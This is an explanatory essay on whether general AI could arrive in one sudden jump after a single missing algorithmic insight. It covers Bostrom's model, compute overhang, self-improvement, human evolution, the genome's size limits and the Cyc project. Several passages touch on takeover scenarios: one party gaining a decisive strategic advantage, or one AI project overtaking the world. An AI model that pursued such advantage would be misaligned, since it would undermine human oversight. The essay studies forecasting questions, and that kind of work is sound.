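# The missing key insight argument for a sudden jump to general AI

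## The argument and how it can be tested

The missing key insight argument holds that general artificial intelligence (AGI) depends on one algorithmic idea that nobody has found yet. AGI means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. According to the argument, AI will stay weak until someone finds the missing idea, then become very strong in a single step. Writers also call this idea the "secret sauce" or the "one algorithm". Some opponents of the argument think intelligence consists of a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, none decisive alone. Others think researchers already have the general methods and need only more computing power.

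Whether general AI arrives suddenly matters for planning. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the research group AI Impacts links sudden progress in particular to one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else and to a single high-stakes deployment. Both become less likely if weaker systems come first and rivals have time to catch up.

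### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that if human-level AI comes late because programmers fail for a long time to find one key insight, the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level" when the final breakthrough comes. Bostrom offers this as one of several situations in which improvement could be very easy, and concludes that nobody can say with confidence how hard it will be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level system.

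The passage belongs to a simple model of progress:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so a highly recalcitrant system barely improves even with great effort. Bostrom calls the expression qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its terms.

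In this model, recalcitrance (the denominator) is high while a key insight is missing, so a great deal of effort produces little progress. Once someone has the idea, recalcitrance collapses, and effort, which has probably grown in the meantime, produces a lot. Bostrom suggests that the search for AI might look lost until it is a few steps from success. A flat record of progress is therefore compatible with a jump next year, which makes the claim hard to test by extending a trend line.

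Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, wrote in an online discussion that general intelligence is "a discrete thing you can invent at a particular time". Bensinger meant the ability to carry out long chains of reasoning that steer messy physical surroundings into chosen states, as scientists and engineers do, and compared it to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, if the board were the physical world. In a recent version of the argument, *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" yet to be discovered, and expects a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI to emerge suddenly from it.

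### The premises

Written out, the argument needs four premises.

1. General intelligence has a simple core: a single algorithmic idea without which nobody can build general AI, and with which they soon can.
2. Present AI systems lack that idea.
3. Partial versions of the idea are worth little, so no run of steadily better half-general systems comes before the full one.
4. The resources needed to exploit the idea, such as computing power and data, are already in place when someone finds it.
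5. Therefore its discovery produces a discontinuity, a single advance that puts AI capability well above its earlier trend.

The third premise matters at least as much to the argument as simplicity, which gets most of the attention. A simple idea can perform badly at first and improve over twenty years without any jump, so the argument also has to explain why half the idea is nearly useless. Bostrom describes one possible mechanism, in which an AI has two subsystems, one full of specialised techniques and one that reasons generally, and always uses whichever answer is better. While the general reasoner is the weaker of the two, improving it changes nothing that an observer can see. Once it overtakes the specialised subsystem, the whole machine begins to improve at the general reasoner's pace, although nobody is working any harder. The speed of improvement changes, but the general reasoner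 existed all along. The mechanism therefore shows how progress could stay hidden, which is a weaker claim than premise 3's, that half the idea is nearly useless.

The missing idea could be large or small. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on arguments about AI, distinguishes a secret sauce, which is a large conceptual breakthrough, from a missing gear, which is a small last piece that makes an almost finished machine work. It also describes payoff thresholds, where no particular piece is missing, but an AI starts to help with AI research only when a small improvement takes it past some level. Any of these could cause a sudden gain in usefulness, so the gain alone does not show that somebody found a key insight.

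People can also disagree about what counts as a partial version under premise 3. In the discussion with Bensinger, a critic named three systems that seemed to reason about the physical world, though poorly: OpenAI's language model GPT-3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero and Tesla's Autopilot. Bensinger rejected MuZero and Autopilot. Bensinger could see a case for GPT-3 but did not think it was really reasoning this way. If defenders of the argument can decide afterwards which earlier systems count, premise 3 can never be shown false, so the definition has to be fixed in advance. Here, a precursor means an earlier, weaker system that already uses the idea later credited with the breakthrough.

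### Why anyone expects a simple core

AI Impacts collected the reasons in the "One algorithm" entry of its survey. The argument starts from the claim that people tend to discover simple technologies in few steps, perhaps one, and that if the technology is also valuable, each step should bring a large gain. AI Impacts then lists grounds for thinking intelligence is simple in this way. The short biological distance between chimpanzees and people suggests that evolution found it fairly quickly. Some people also find it conceivable that the mental moves needed for Go are nearly all the moves needed for a large class of intellectual work, once a system can orient itself in many different contexts. And deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and adjustment.

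Neuroscience also offers some support for the argument. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views of the brain. One is that it is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, each with its own job. The other is that a single general learning algorithm accounts for most of what the brain does, an idea that goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex has much the same architecture throughout. Byrnes takes the second view and adds that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome.

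These grounds do not all support the same conclusion. If deep learning is the one algorithm, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. AI Impacts therefore splits the argument into two branches. If the algorithm is still missing, its discovery should bring a discontinuity. If researchers already have it, they only need to accumulate enough hardware, and progress would ordinarily be continuous, although some people expect a jump there too. The missing key insight argument is only the first branch, so someone persuaded by the evidence for a simple core still has to show that existing systems lack it.

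AI Impacts judged the argument weak. People have invented many simple things before, and large jumps in technology are rare, so simplicity alone can't raise the odds much. The group would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if very simple inventions also turned out to tend to cause jumps that earlier searches had missed. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, similarly objected that a late key insight is conceivable in any project and has no particular connection with intelligence. This objection seems right about Bostrom's one sentence, but less clearly right about Bensinger's and Byrnes's versions, which both offer reasons specific to minds.

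### Resources waiting for an idea

Premise 4 describes an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a project can apply as soon as the missing idea is found. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the hardware case as one where enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time anyone has the software. The alternative is that the software is developed before the hardware is cheap enough to run it.

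*Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's summary of a talk with Carl Shulman, explains the mechanism. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving none for extra copies, and further growth must wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving past the necessary level until someone finds the missing idea, and the discoverers can then immediately run many copies, or faster and bigger ones. A longer wait makes the jump sharper, and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth. He also suggested that software might lag because insights are rare and come in sequence, so ten thousand people working for a year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten.

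Suppose an undiscovered algorithm needs an amount C of training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and that typical large training runs first reach C in year 0. Until someone finds the algorithm, researchers spend their compute on other methods. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024. At that rate, runs reach 4.1C after one year, about 17C after two and about 69C after three. Whoever finds the algorithm in year 3 can give it about 69 times the compute it needs, using runs of a size the field already pays for. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and the algorithm is found t years after runs first reach C, the multiple is g to the power t.

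The factor is sensitive to both numbers. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate, 3.7 to 4.6, gives a factor of 51 to 97 after the same three years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, which would give 125. The overhang would also be much larger if a giant company found the idea than if a university department did. Most of the long-run growth comes from higher spending, according to Epoch AI, and a group on a fixed budget gains only from better chips. Performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, which would give such a group a factor of 3.3 over three years.

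Growth rates like these also rest partly on outside estimates of how much compute companies used. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The figure of 69 is best taken as an illustration of the mechanism.

An overhang can lead to a steep climb rather than a jump. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that an overhang existed between about 2010 and 2018, when machine learning experiments were small relative to the computers available. On this account, developers noticed that deep learning improved with scale and used up the spare computing capacity over several years, with small but fast-growing clusters of chips.

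The argument also needs a reason why the resources would still be unused. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why a human-level system that could read at enormous speed would not have read most of the internet already, when it was less capable. Someone replied that systems below human level might be unable to read at all, but acknowledged that the sudden ability to read would then need an explanation, which the overhang cannot provide. AI Impacts makes the same point about copying software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines overnight, but on each machine it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Spare resources can enlarge a jump but not cause one, so the argument still depends on premises 1 and 3.

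### Self-improvement needs no missing insight

People often confuse the missing insight with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. The two affect different terms in Bostrom's formula. Finding a missing insight lowers recalcitrance, while self-improvement raises optimization power because the system adds its own effort to that of its designers.

In Bostrom's simplest case, recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from the AI, in proportion to its intelligence I. Then dI/dt = I/k, where k is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth, I = Ae^(t/k). In a second case, outside effort is constant and each gain in intelligence makes the next proportionally easier. Suppose a system has been doubling in capacity every 18 months. Once its own contribution equals everyone else's, it would double again in 7.5 months and grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months.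 Bostrom intends these cases as illustrations, and neither involves a discovery. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop might look much like a discontinuity from outside, but is not strictly one, since each step is only a little faster than the last.

If AI systems speed up AI research, that supports the feedback loop but isn't evidence for a missing insight. Shulman has used this distinction to object that a secret sauce with no cruder predecessors, arriving just as self-improvement gets going, would be a "separate, additional miracle". Bensinger answered that there is only one event, because a system able to do science in general can also do AI research, so inventing general intelligence starts the feedback loop. This answer is sound if general intelligence is one discrete thing, but anyone who expects general AI to come from scaling up existing systems would still see a coincidence.

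### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of past progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation, which for a steady trend comes to this:

size in years = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. Researchers have to judge what the earlier trend was, and a straight line and an exponential curve fitted to the same points can give discontinuities of quite different sizes.

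Computer chess provides a real example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and computes their Elo ratings from the results. In its 2018 survey, AI Impacts found a jump in these ratings in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later AI Impacts report, put what appears to be the same jump at four years and dated it to 2008. The jump stands out only because progress was otherwise regular.

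The choice of measure can determine the result before anything is calculated. The first item of any new kind takes a count from zero to one, which amounts to infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside. Bensinger relies on this step in arguing that going from no general AI to some general AI is a jump the size of general AI, just as the first version of Microsoft Word was a jump the size of Microsoft Word. AI Impacts replies that an important first step should also show up in some broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The first aeroplane, for example, took the width of flying machines from zero to 40 feet, but nobody cared about that measure. It is fair to ask for a jump in a broader measure, since the argument's defenders predict enormous practical effects, which would show up in measures that already exist.

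### Four questions for every case

Past cases can't establish premise 2, because an idea nobody has found leaves no record, but they can show whether single ideas have worked the way the rest of the argument requires. Four questions help check this, and the chess jump is a convenient first case to apply them to.

1. **Was one ingredient responsible?** The cleanest test removes the ingredient, keeps everything else, and sees how much of the gain survives. In chess the association brought in faster computers at about the same time as a new program, Rybka 3, and both raised the ratings. Part of Rybka's own gain came from Larry Kaufman's tuning of the function that scores positions, by field testing, according to *The new chess world champion* (2014).

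2. **Did weaker precursors exist?** If earlier systems used the same idea and were already somewhat useful, premise 3 fails for that case. Rybka 3 took over from Rybka 2.3.1, which had led the same list.

3. **How large was the jump?** The answer should be in years of past progress, on a measure that people were already trying to improve. The measure also has to be able to register the gain. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing as chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss, a model's error at predicting text after the first stage of training, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so an advance in that later stage would leave no mark on it. The chess jump was four or five years.

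4. **Did the gain spread to broad ability?** A key insight for general intelligence should raise performance on many unrelated tasks at about the same time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical scale that places many tests and models on one line, which helps in comparing systems that never took the same test. A single score can still rise because of a few kinds of task, so the separate results matter as well. Rybka 3 got better at chess and at nothing else.

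## Human evolution: a small biological change with large effects

Human evolution is the most cited evidence for a key insight. People and chimpanzees share an ancestor from about six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and their DNA is still very similar. Yet only people build nuclear reactors and spacecraft. If a small change to an ape's brain made this possible, general intelligence may depend on very few ideas, perhaps only one.

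### How small the genetic difference is

The familiar figure of 99% shared DNA comes from early comparisons of protein-coding sequences, which are a minor part of the genome. *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* gives later figures of 1.23% of human DNA for single-letter differences and about 3% for larger insertions and deletions. These comparisons still left out many repetitive stretches. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, sequenced six ape species almost completely and found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome does not align one to one with the others.

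In a genome of about 3.1 billion letters, 1.23% is roughly 38 million single-letter differences. Most of them probably do nothing important. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, searched for the places where human DNA has changed fastest since the common ancestor, and found 1,596 regions covering 0.05% of the genome. Some of these regions raise the activity of genes in the developing brain. But they also mutate unusually often, so rapid change alone does not show that a region matters. The same method found 2,517 such regions in chimpanzees, so humans do not stand out for the amount of rapid change. The genetic evidence so far is about equally consistent with a handful of decisive mutations and with thousands of minor ones.

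### Many abilities from few genes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the most of this evidence. The argument begins with the slowness of natural selection. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses two standard approximations. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of s in a population of N. Then:

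chance of spreading to the whole population ≈ 2s

generations needed to spread ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance of spreading, and takes about 875 generations if it does. Many mutations can spread at once if they are useful independently. But a mutation that helps only alongside another can't spread until the other is common, so complicated machinery must evolve largely in sequence. At 25 years per generation, six million years is 240,000 generations, enough for about 270 such steps in a row. This would explain why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with adjustments rather than new organs.

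In written comments on the views of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky noted that building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). None of our distant ancestors practised these, so selection cannot have supplied a separate skill for each. Brains that selection had shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for all three. He concluded that, since natural selection works by adding genes, "and not too many of them", adding some modest number of genes to a chimpanzee must make it capable in many domains at once.

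Yudkowsky also uses the comparison to support the argument's third premise, that partial versions are worth little. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", but they have had far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

Human evolution is good evidence that a small addition can have very wide effects. It is weaker evidence for a single key insight, because 270 dependent steps, though few for evolution, would be a lot for one idea. The addition also works only on top of a chimpanzee brain, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as the icing on a cake of chimpanzee intelligence, and by that description the human change resembles a missing gear more than a secret sauce.

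### What evolution was selecting for

According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, a wiki page on the dispute, Christiano replied to the chimpanzee comparison in a 2018 blog post. Ngo (2020) quotes the reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argued that selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced as chimpanzees, which depended little on science or technology. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at technology, but selection would not have favoured those changes. Knowledge mainly benefits groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation. Once conditions changed and these abilities became advantageous, selection could improve them quickly.

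Unlike evolution, AI developers aim at useful systems from the start. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve fairly steadily, and he adds that human technology usually develops this way. If he is right, humans succeeded suddenly because what selection rewarded changed, and their success is weak evidence about whether intelligence has a simple core.

In the 2021 comments, Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for generality, since neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be general. But Yudkowsky thought this difference did not show that the engineers' progress would be smooth, and that Christiano had simply assumed it would be. Whatever selection was favouring, evolution found a small design change that generalised very widely, so such changes exist, and AI researchers might not find one until late. Yudkowsky did allow that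 other kinds of technology could improve more smoothly, and thought progress was somewhat smoother with gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections.

Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's reply does not establish smooth progress, but the reply does weaken the evidence for a jump, because the speed of progress while the target is changing is a poor guide to its speed when the target is fixed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* concedes that as early humans did more with their brains, competition among them would have depended more on brains, and selection on intelligence almost certainly grew stronger. The large gap between humans and chimpanzees may therefore have come from a large amount of selection with ordinary returns rather than a small amount with enormous returns.

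### How likely engineers are to miss the same thing

Ngo, an AI researcher, split Christiano's reply into two claims and gave each a probability, calling the numbers very rough. Ngo gave 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. Christiano's reply depends on both claims. If they were independent, the chance of both being true would be 15%, though Ngo does not combine them.

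Ngo is doubtful about developers because important abilities are hard to recognise in advance. Ngo suspects that, before anyone had seen an animal learn from culture, an observer would not have predicted that cultural learning would bring chimpanzees huge benefits. Developers also leave most of the design of a modern AI system to the training process. They may reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills generalise, in which case they could repeat some of evolution's mistakes.

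For the claim about animals, Ngo considered why no other species has anything close to human culture. For example, parrots can form words but have no language of their own.

| Main reason other animals lack advanced culture | Credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use without strong general and social skills | 40% | Abilities might rise quickly once those skills are good enough |
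| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Christiano's reply gains support |
| Cultural skills are too complex for animals with weaker general and social skills | 15% | Some important abilities might come quickly once others are in place |

The two reasons that point towards rapid progress together get 55%. In both, ordinary skills build up for a long time until culture becomes useful or learnable, without any missing idea. Someone who thinks general intelligence comes from many accumulated parts could therefore accept either reason and still expect a sudden gain. Ngo concluded that Christiano's reply was plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast transition.

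### One structure throughout the cortex

Another biological argument for a simple core rests on Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a uniform structure. We would expect this uniformity if one learning procedure handles vision, hearing and language, but not if each needs its own machinery.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* reviews experiments that test this idea. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed the pattern detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of people who navigate by echoes and found that they process the echoes mostly in cortex that normally serves vision. However, each cortical area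 lies in nearly the same place in every individual of a species, as one would expect if evolution had specialized each area for its function. Some of that regularity could also come from the wiring, since the nerves from the eyes normally arrive in the same place.

The experiments make a good case that much of the cortex can learn more than one job, and Byrnes's forecast is partly based on this. But ferrets and chimpanzees also have a general-purpose cortex. If the cortex's learning procedure is the simple core of intelligence, it evolved long before humans did, and animals had it for millions of years without inventing much. It therefore can't be the small change that separates humans from chimpanzees. One could reply that humans run the same procedure on a larger brain, but that would be evidence for scaling up a known method rather than for a missing insight.

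### What the size of the genome limits

The human genome is also rather short. DNA has four letters, so each carries 2 bits of information, and the total is easy to work out:

3.1 billion letters × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Much of the human genome concerns metabolism, other organs and the basic workings of cells, so the instructions for the brain must fit into a fraction of it. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the capacity of the genome, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* notes that a genome could list them for a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer, but that larger brains must grow by repeating simple patterns. The main visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, yet the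 instructions for building it may be no longer than those for a much smaller area.

The calculation puts an upper limit on how much design information a child can inherit through DNA. It rules out theories in which people are born with detailed knowledge stored in trillions of connections, and it implies that most of an adult's abilities come from growth and learning.

The limit on the number of separate ideas is much looser. If a tenth of the genome described the brain, there would be room for about 775 mechanisms of 100 kilobytes each, the equivalent of a few thousand lines of computer code per mechanism. The genome could hold one learning algorithm or hundreds of specialised tricks. The calculation does not limit how long people would need to search for the design, since a short program can be extremely hard to find. It also does not show how much computing power the finished design would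 use, or how much experience it would need to become intelligent.

### Many specialised programs

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that the genome does contain a large collection of such tricks, with separate programs for recognising faces, finding food, choosing mates and watching for predators. Tooby (2015) argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that any program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. If so, there can be no master algorithm to discover, and intelligence grows by adding different programs.

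Tooby's main reason is that the world is vastly more complicated than any brain. A program small enough to fit in a brain can succeed only by exploiting regularities in one area and ignoring almost everything else. Evolution then has to make these programs work together. Something must decide which program to trust in each situation and translate information from one program into a form another can use. For example, when Tooby once got stuck halfway up a cliff, his fear of falling conflicted with his need to climb to safety.

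This is an argument about what brains must be like, with a few illustrations. The strongest evidence for it is probably the fixed positions of the cortical areas. The ferret experiment counts against the view that evolution built a dedicated cortex for each sense, and people's ability to do nuclear engineering counts against the view that every human ability has its own evolved program. A weaker version, in which people combine inherited programs to solve new problems, is consistent with both. It is also compatible with the key insight argument, because a better way of coordinating the programs might be one small change that made all of them more useful.

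### A larger brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as an enlarged primate brain, not a special design. It has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. If size accounts for most of the difference in intelligence, human intelligence did not require a new algorithm, and the nearest equivalent in AI would be a bigger computer.

Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a larger brain alone was not enough to produce human intelligence. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If making the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, four times larger had been enough to produce a modern human, the change should not have taken about five million years. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, which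 accounts for about 9% of the variation, and differences in childhood nutrition could explain part of the correlation.

The comparison with *Australopithecus* is indirect, though. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and large heads make childbirth difficult. Brain size might have grown slowly for these reasons even if no better algorithm was needed.

Yudkowsky's point about energy is more informative. If better algorithms had only let early humans do the same thinking with less brain tissue, selection should have shrunk their brains to save energy. Brains grew instead, so the improvements must have made additional tissue more valuable. In that case, larger size and better design each made the other more useful, and we can't tell from the fossil record how much each contributed. Even if size contributed most, AI Impacts sees no reason to expect a jump in AI, because developers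 who found that more hardware brought disproportionately large gains would already be using a lot of it by the time their systems became impressive.

### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich traces human success mainly to culture. People learn from one another, and useful knowledge builds up over generations. As it does, natural selection favours people with bigger brains who are better at learning from others, and they add to that knowledge. On this view, a human without the knowledge of earlier generations would be far less capable than human civilisation suggests.

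The timing of human achievements fits this well. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes economist Robin Hanson's list of the times when growth sped up sharply: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. People went from farming to industry to nuclear reactors with essentially the same brains.

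Culture could also turn a gradual improvement into a sudden takeoff. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully learners copy a skill. If each attempt to copy succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. If a species slowly and steadily became better at copying, its knowledge would begin to last much longer, even if its members gained no new way of reasoning.

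Yudkowsky takes the cultural explanation seriously, and points out that any part of human success due to writing or larger populations cannot also be credited to better brains. But he argues that culture depends on brains that can understand the knowledge passed down to them. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from mind to mind would probably still never learn linear algebra. Yudkowsky also doubts that learning to accumulate knowledge was the last such threshold, since humans still cannot copy their skills exactly or rewrite their own minds.

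In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. In most species, an animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Human culture removed much of that loss, and progress sped up enormously. AI training has no comparable loss to remove, so Pope does not expect AI to repeat the jump. The contrast with other animals is less absolute than this suggests. *Chimpanzee material culture* reports that separate chimpanzee communities have different sets of tools, and that some of the differences are probably customs. Chimpanzees do pass on some of what they learn, but they seem to build very little on it.

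### The four questions

We can't test whether one ingredient was responsible, because that would require rerunning human evolution without, say, language while keeping the rest. Algorithms, brain size and culture all changed over the same few million years, and each made the others more valuable. The evidence favours several causes that worked together, though a single cause is possible.

Weaker precursors existed. Chimpanzees make tools, and *Chimpanzee material culture* describes the gap between their technology and that of human foragers as surprisingly narrow, at least for getting food. But chimpanzees are an imperfect stand-in for our ancestors. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* notes that some researchers think neither chimpanzees nor bonobos closely resemble the ancestor they share with us. *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, which came between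 that ancestor and modern people, are better precursors, but they are extinct, so a comparison of living species leaves them out. All of these earlier species changed the world little, which gives Premise 3 some support.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the measure. Brain volume quadrupled in about five million years, and Yudkowsky reads the record of skulls, tools and campfires as roughly linear or somewhat accelerating. Human effects on the planet rose far more abruptly, but mostly within the last 10,000 years, and they are a poor test because evolution did not select for them. Evolution did select for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and AI Impacts finds it unclear whether humans surpassed earlier human relatives in that ability by an unusual margin.

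The strongest part of the case is that the gain extended to a broad range of abilities. Humans use the same kind of brain for metallurgy, medicine and spaceflight, none of which existed when it evolved. But developing these fields took tens of thousands of years and millions of people, and no one person has mastered all three.

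## Cyc and the view that intelligence is many accumulated parts

If intelligence consists of a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, the way to build general AI is to keep adding them. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried this with Cyc, a project he started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. He worked on it until his death in 2023.

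Lenat's earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, made discoveries by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM, for example, rediscovered prime numbers. Both programs started well but ran out of interesting things to find, and Lenat concluded that they had too little knowledge. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), he predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would begin to learn for itself by reading and running scientific experiments. Lenat thus also expected a threshold, though he cared more about knowledge than about clever design.

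### How Cyc stored knowledge and reasoned

An entry in Cyc, or assertion, is a statement in formal logic. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the assertion that people love their children:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

One assertion in Cyc, translated into English, is that all people love their children. Most assertions are true only by default, so Cyc can also hold exceptions. Each assertion belongs to a context, because advice that suits a football game, such as standing up to cheer, may not suit a lecture.

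Cyc's staff looked for missing knowledge by reading ordinary texts and noticing what the writers took for granted. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. If the word were "roof" instead of "head", "its" would refer to the barn. Cyc therefore needs the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. Staff then made each assertion as general as they safely could, for example that animals have heads. This saved an enormous amount of work. The 10,000 most common kinds of living things form around 100 million pairs, and Cyc needs facts such as that a moose is not a mouse. Instead of entering these facts pair by pair, the staff gave Cyc the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups are separate unless one is a subgroup of the other.

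To see how inference worked, suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks Cyc whether the person is smiling.

1. Cyc represents the situation in logic and assumes the opposite of what it is trying to show, namely that the person is not smiling.
2. It combines statements two at a time. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the person loves this daughter.
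3. It continues with other assertions. A first step is a significant accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile.
4. The result contradicts the assumption, so Cyc concludes that the person is probably smiling. The chain of steps also serves as its explanation.

A general theorem prover, a program that can carry out any deduction of this kind, was far too slow for tens of millions of assertions. Lenat's team therefore wrote specialised reasoners, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One balances chemical equations, and another works out in advance which places contain which others, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. At each stage of a problem, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, then considers all of them again for the next stage.

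The team kept the theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had timed out on over a million queries in a row. They switched it off about a decade before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. Lenat and Marcus call the team's early search for one fast, general reasoning algorithm a trap, and think there probably isn't one for a language as expressive as Cyc's.

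### What the work produced

Building Cyc up to about 30 million assertions took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to Liu. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, that comes to about eight minutes and seven dollars per assertion, including the time spent on software. Lenat and Marcus report that bigger teams generally got less done in total, because their work was less coherent and had to pass through more layers of management.

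With these assertions, Cyc could answer a huge number of questions that nobody had prepared it for, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. But it never reached the stage of learning for itself, which Lenat had repeatedly predicted. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram never managed to use Cyc, but his *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) calls it a "magnificent experiment" that at least showed that more than logic was needed.

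### Cyc and the four questions

Cyc never made a sudden jump in ability, so it offers no example of one ingredient causing a jump. Switching off the theorem prover was a rough test of whether Cyc needed its most general component. Cyc lost nothing, which fits the many-parts view. But any general method that was too slow would have failed the same test, including one that would have worked well on better hardware.

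Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules within one subject, were weaker precursors that were already useful, and Cyc itself started with rules of that kind. Cyc has no record on public benchmarks, so it is hard to say how steadily it improved after that. Its very broad knowledge did not lead to broad ability.

This result counts against the simplest version of the many-parts view, in which every added part makes a system a little more intelligent. A defender could reply that Cyc still lacked most of the parts. The economist Robin Hanson, who admired the project, thought in 2008 that it held only a small fraction of common sense. But the defender would then have to estimate how much knowledge would be enough, and Lenat's predictions of a threshold had already failed.

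### Hanson's argument

In 2008, Hanson cited Cyc in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. They debated again in person in 2011 and returned to the subject in 2017. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges up to 2013. The main question was whether a single AI project could go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the probability below 1%, and Yudkowsky above 10%.

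Hanson divided a mind into content and architecture. Content is its many small, separable features, such as facts and routines. Architecture is the few features that everything else depends on. He thought most of a mind's power lies in its content. In AI research he had seen endless variations on a few old architectures, in systems that had too little content. He also supposed that there were twenty great architectural insights, each of which made a system twice as effective. Together they would make it about a million (2^20) times as effective. Hanson thought even this "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world, but he gave no calculation to support that claim.

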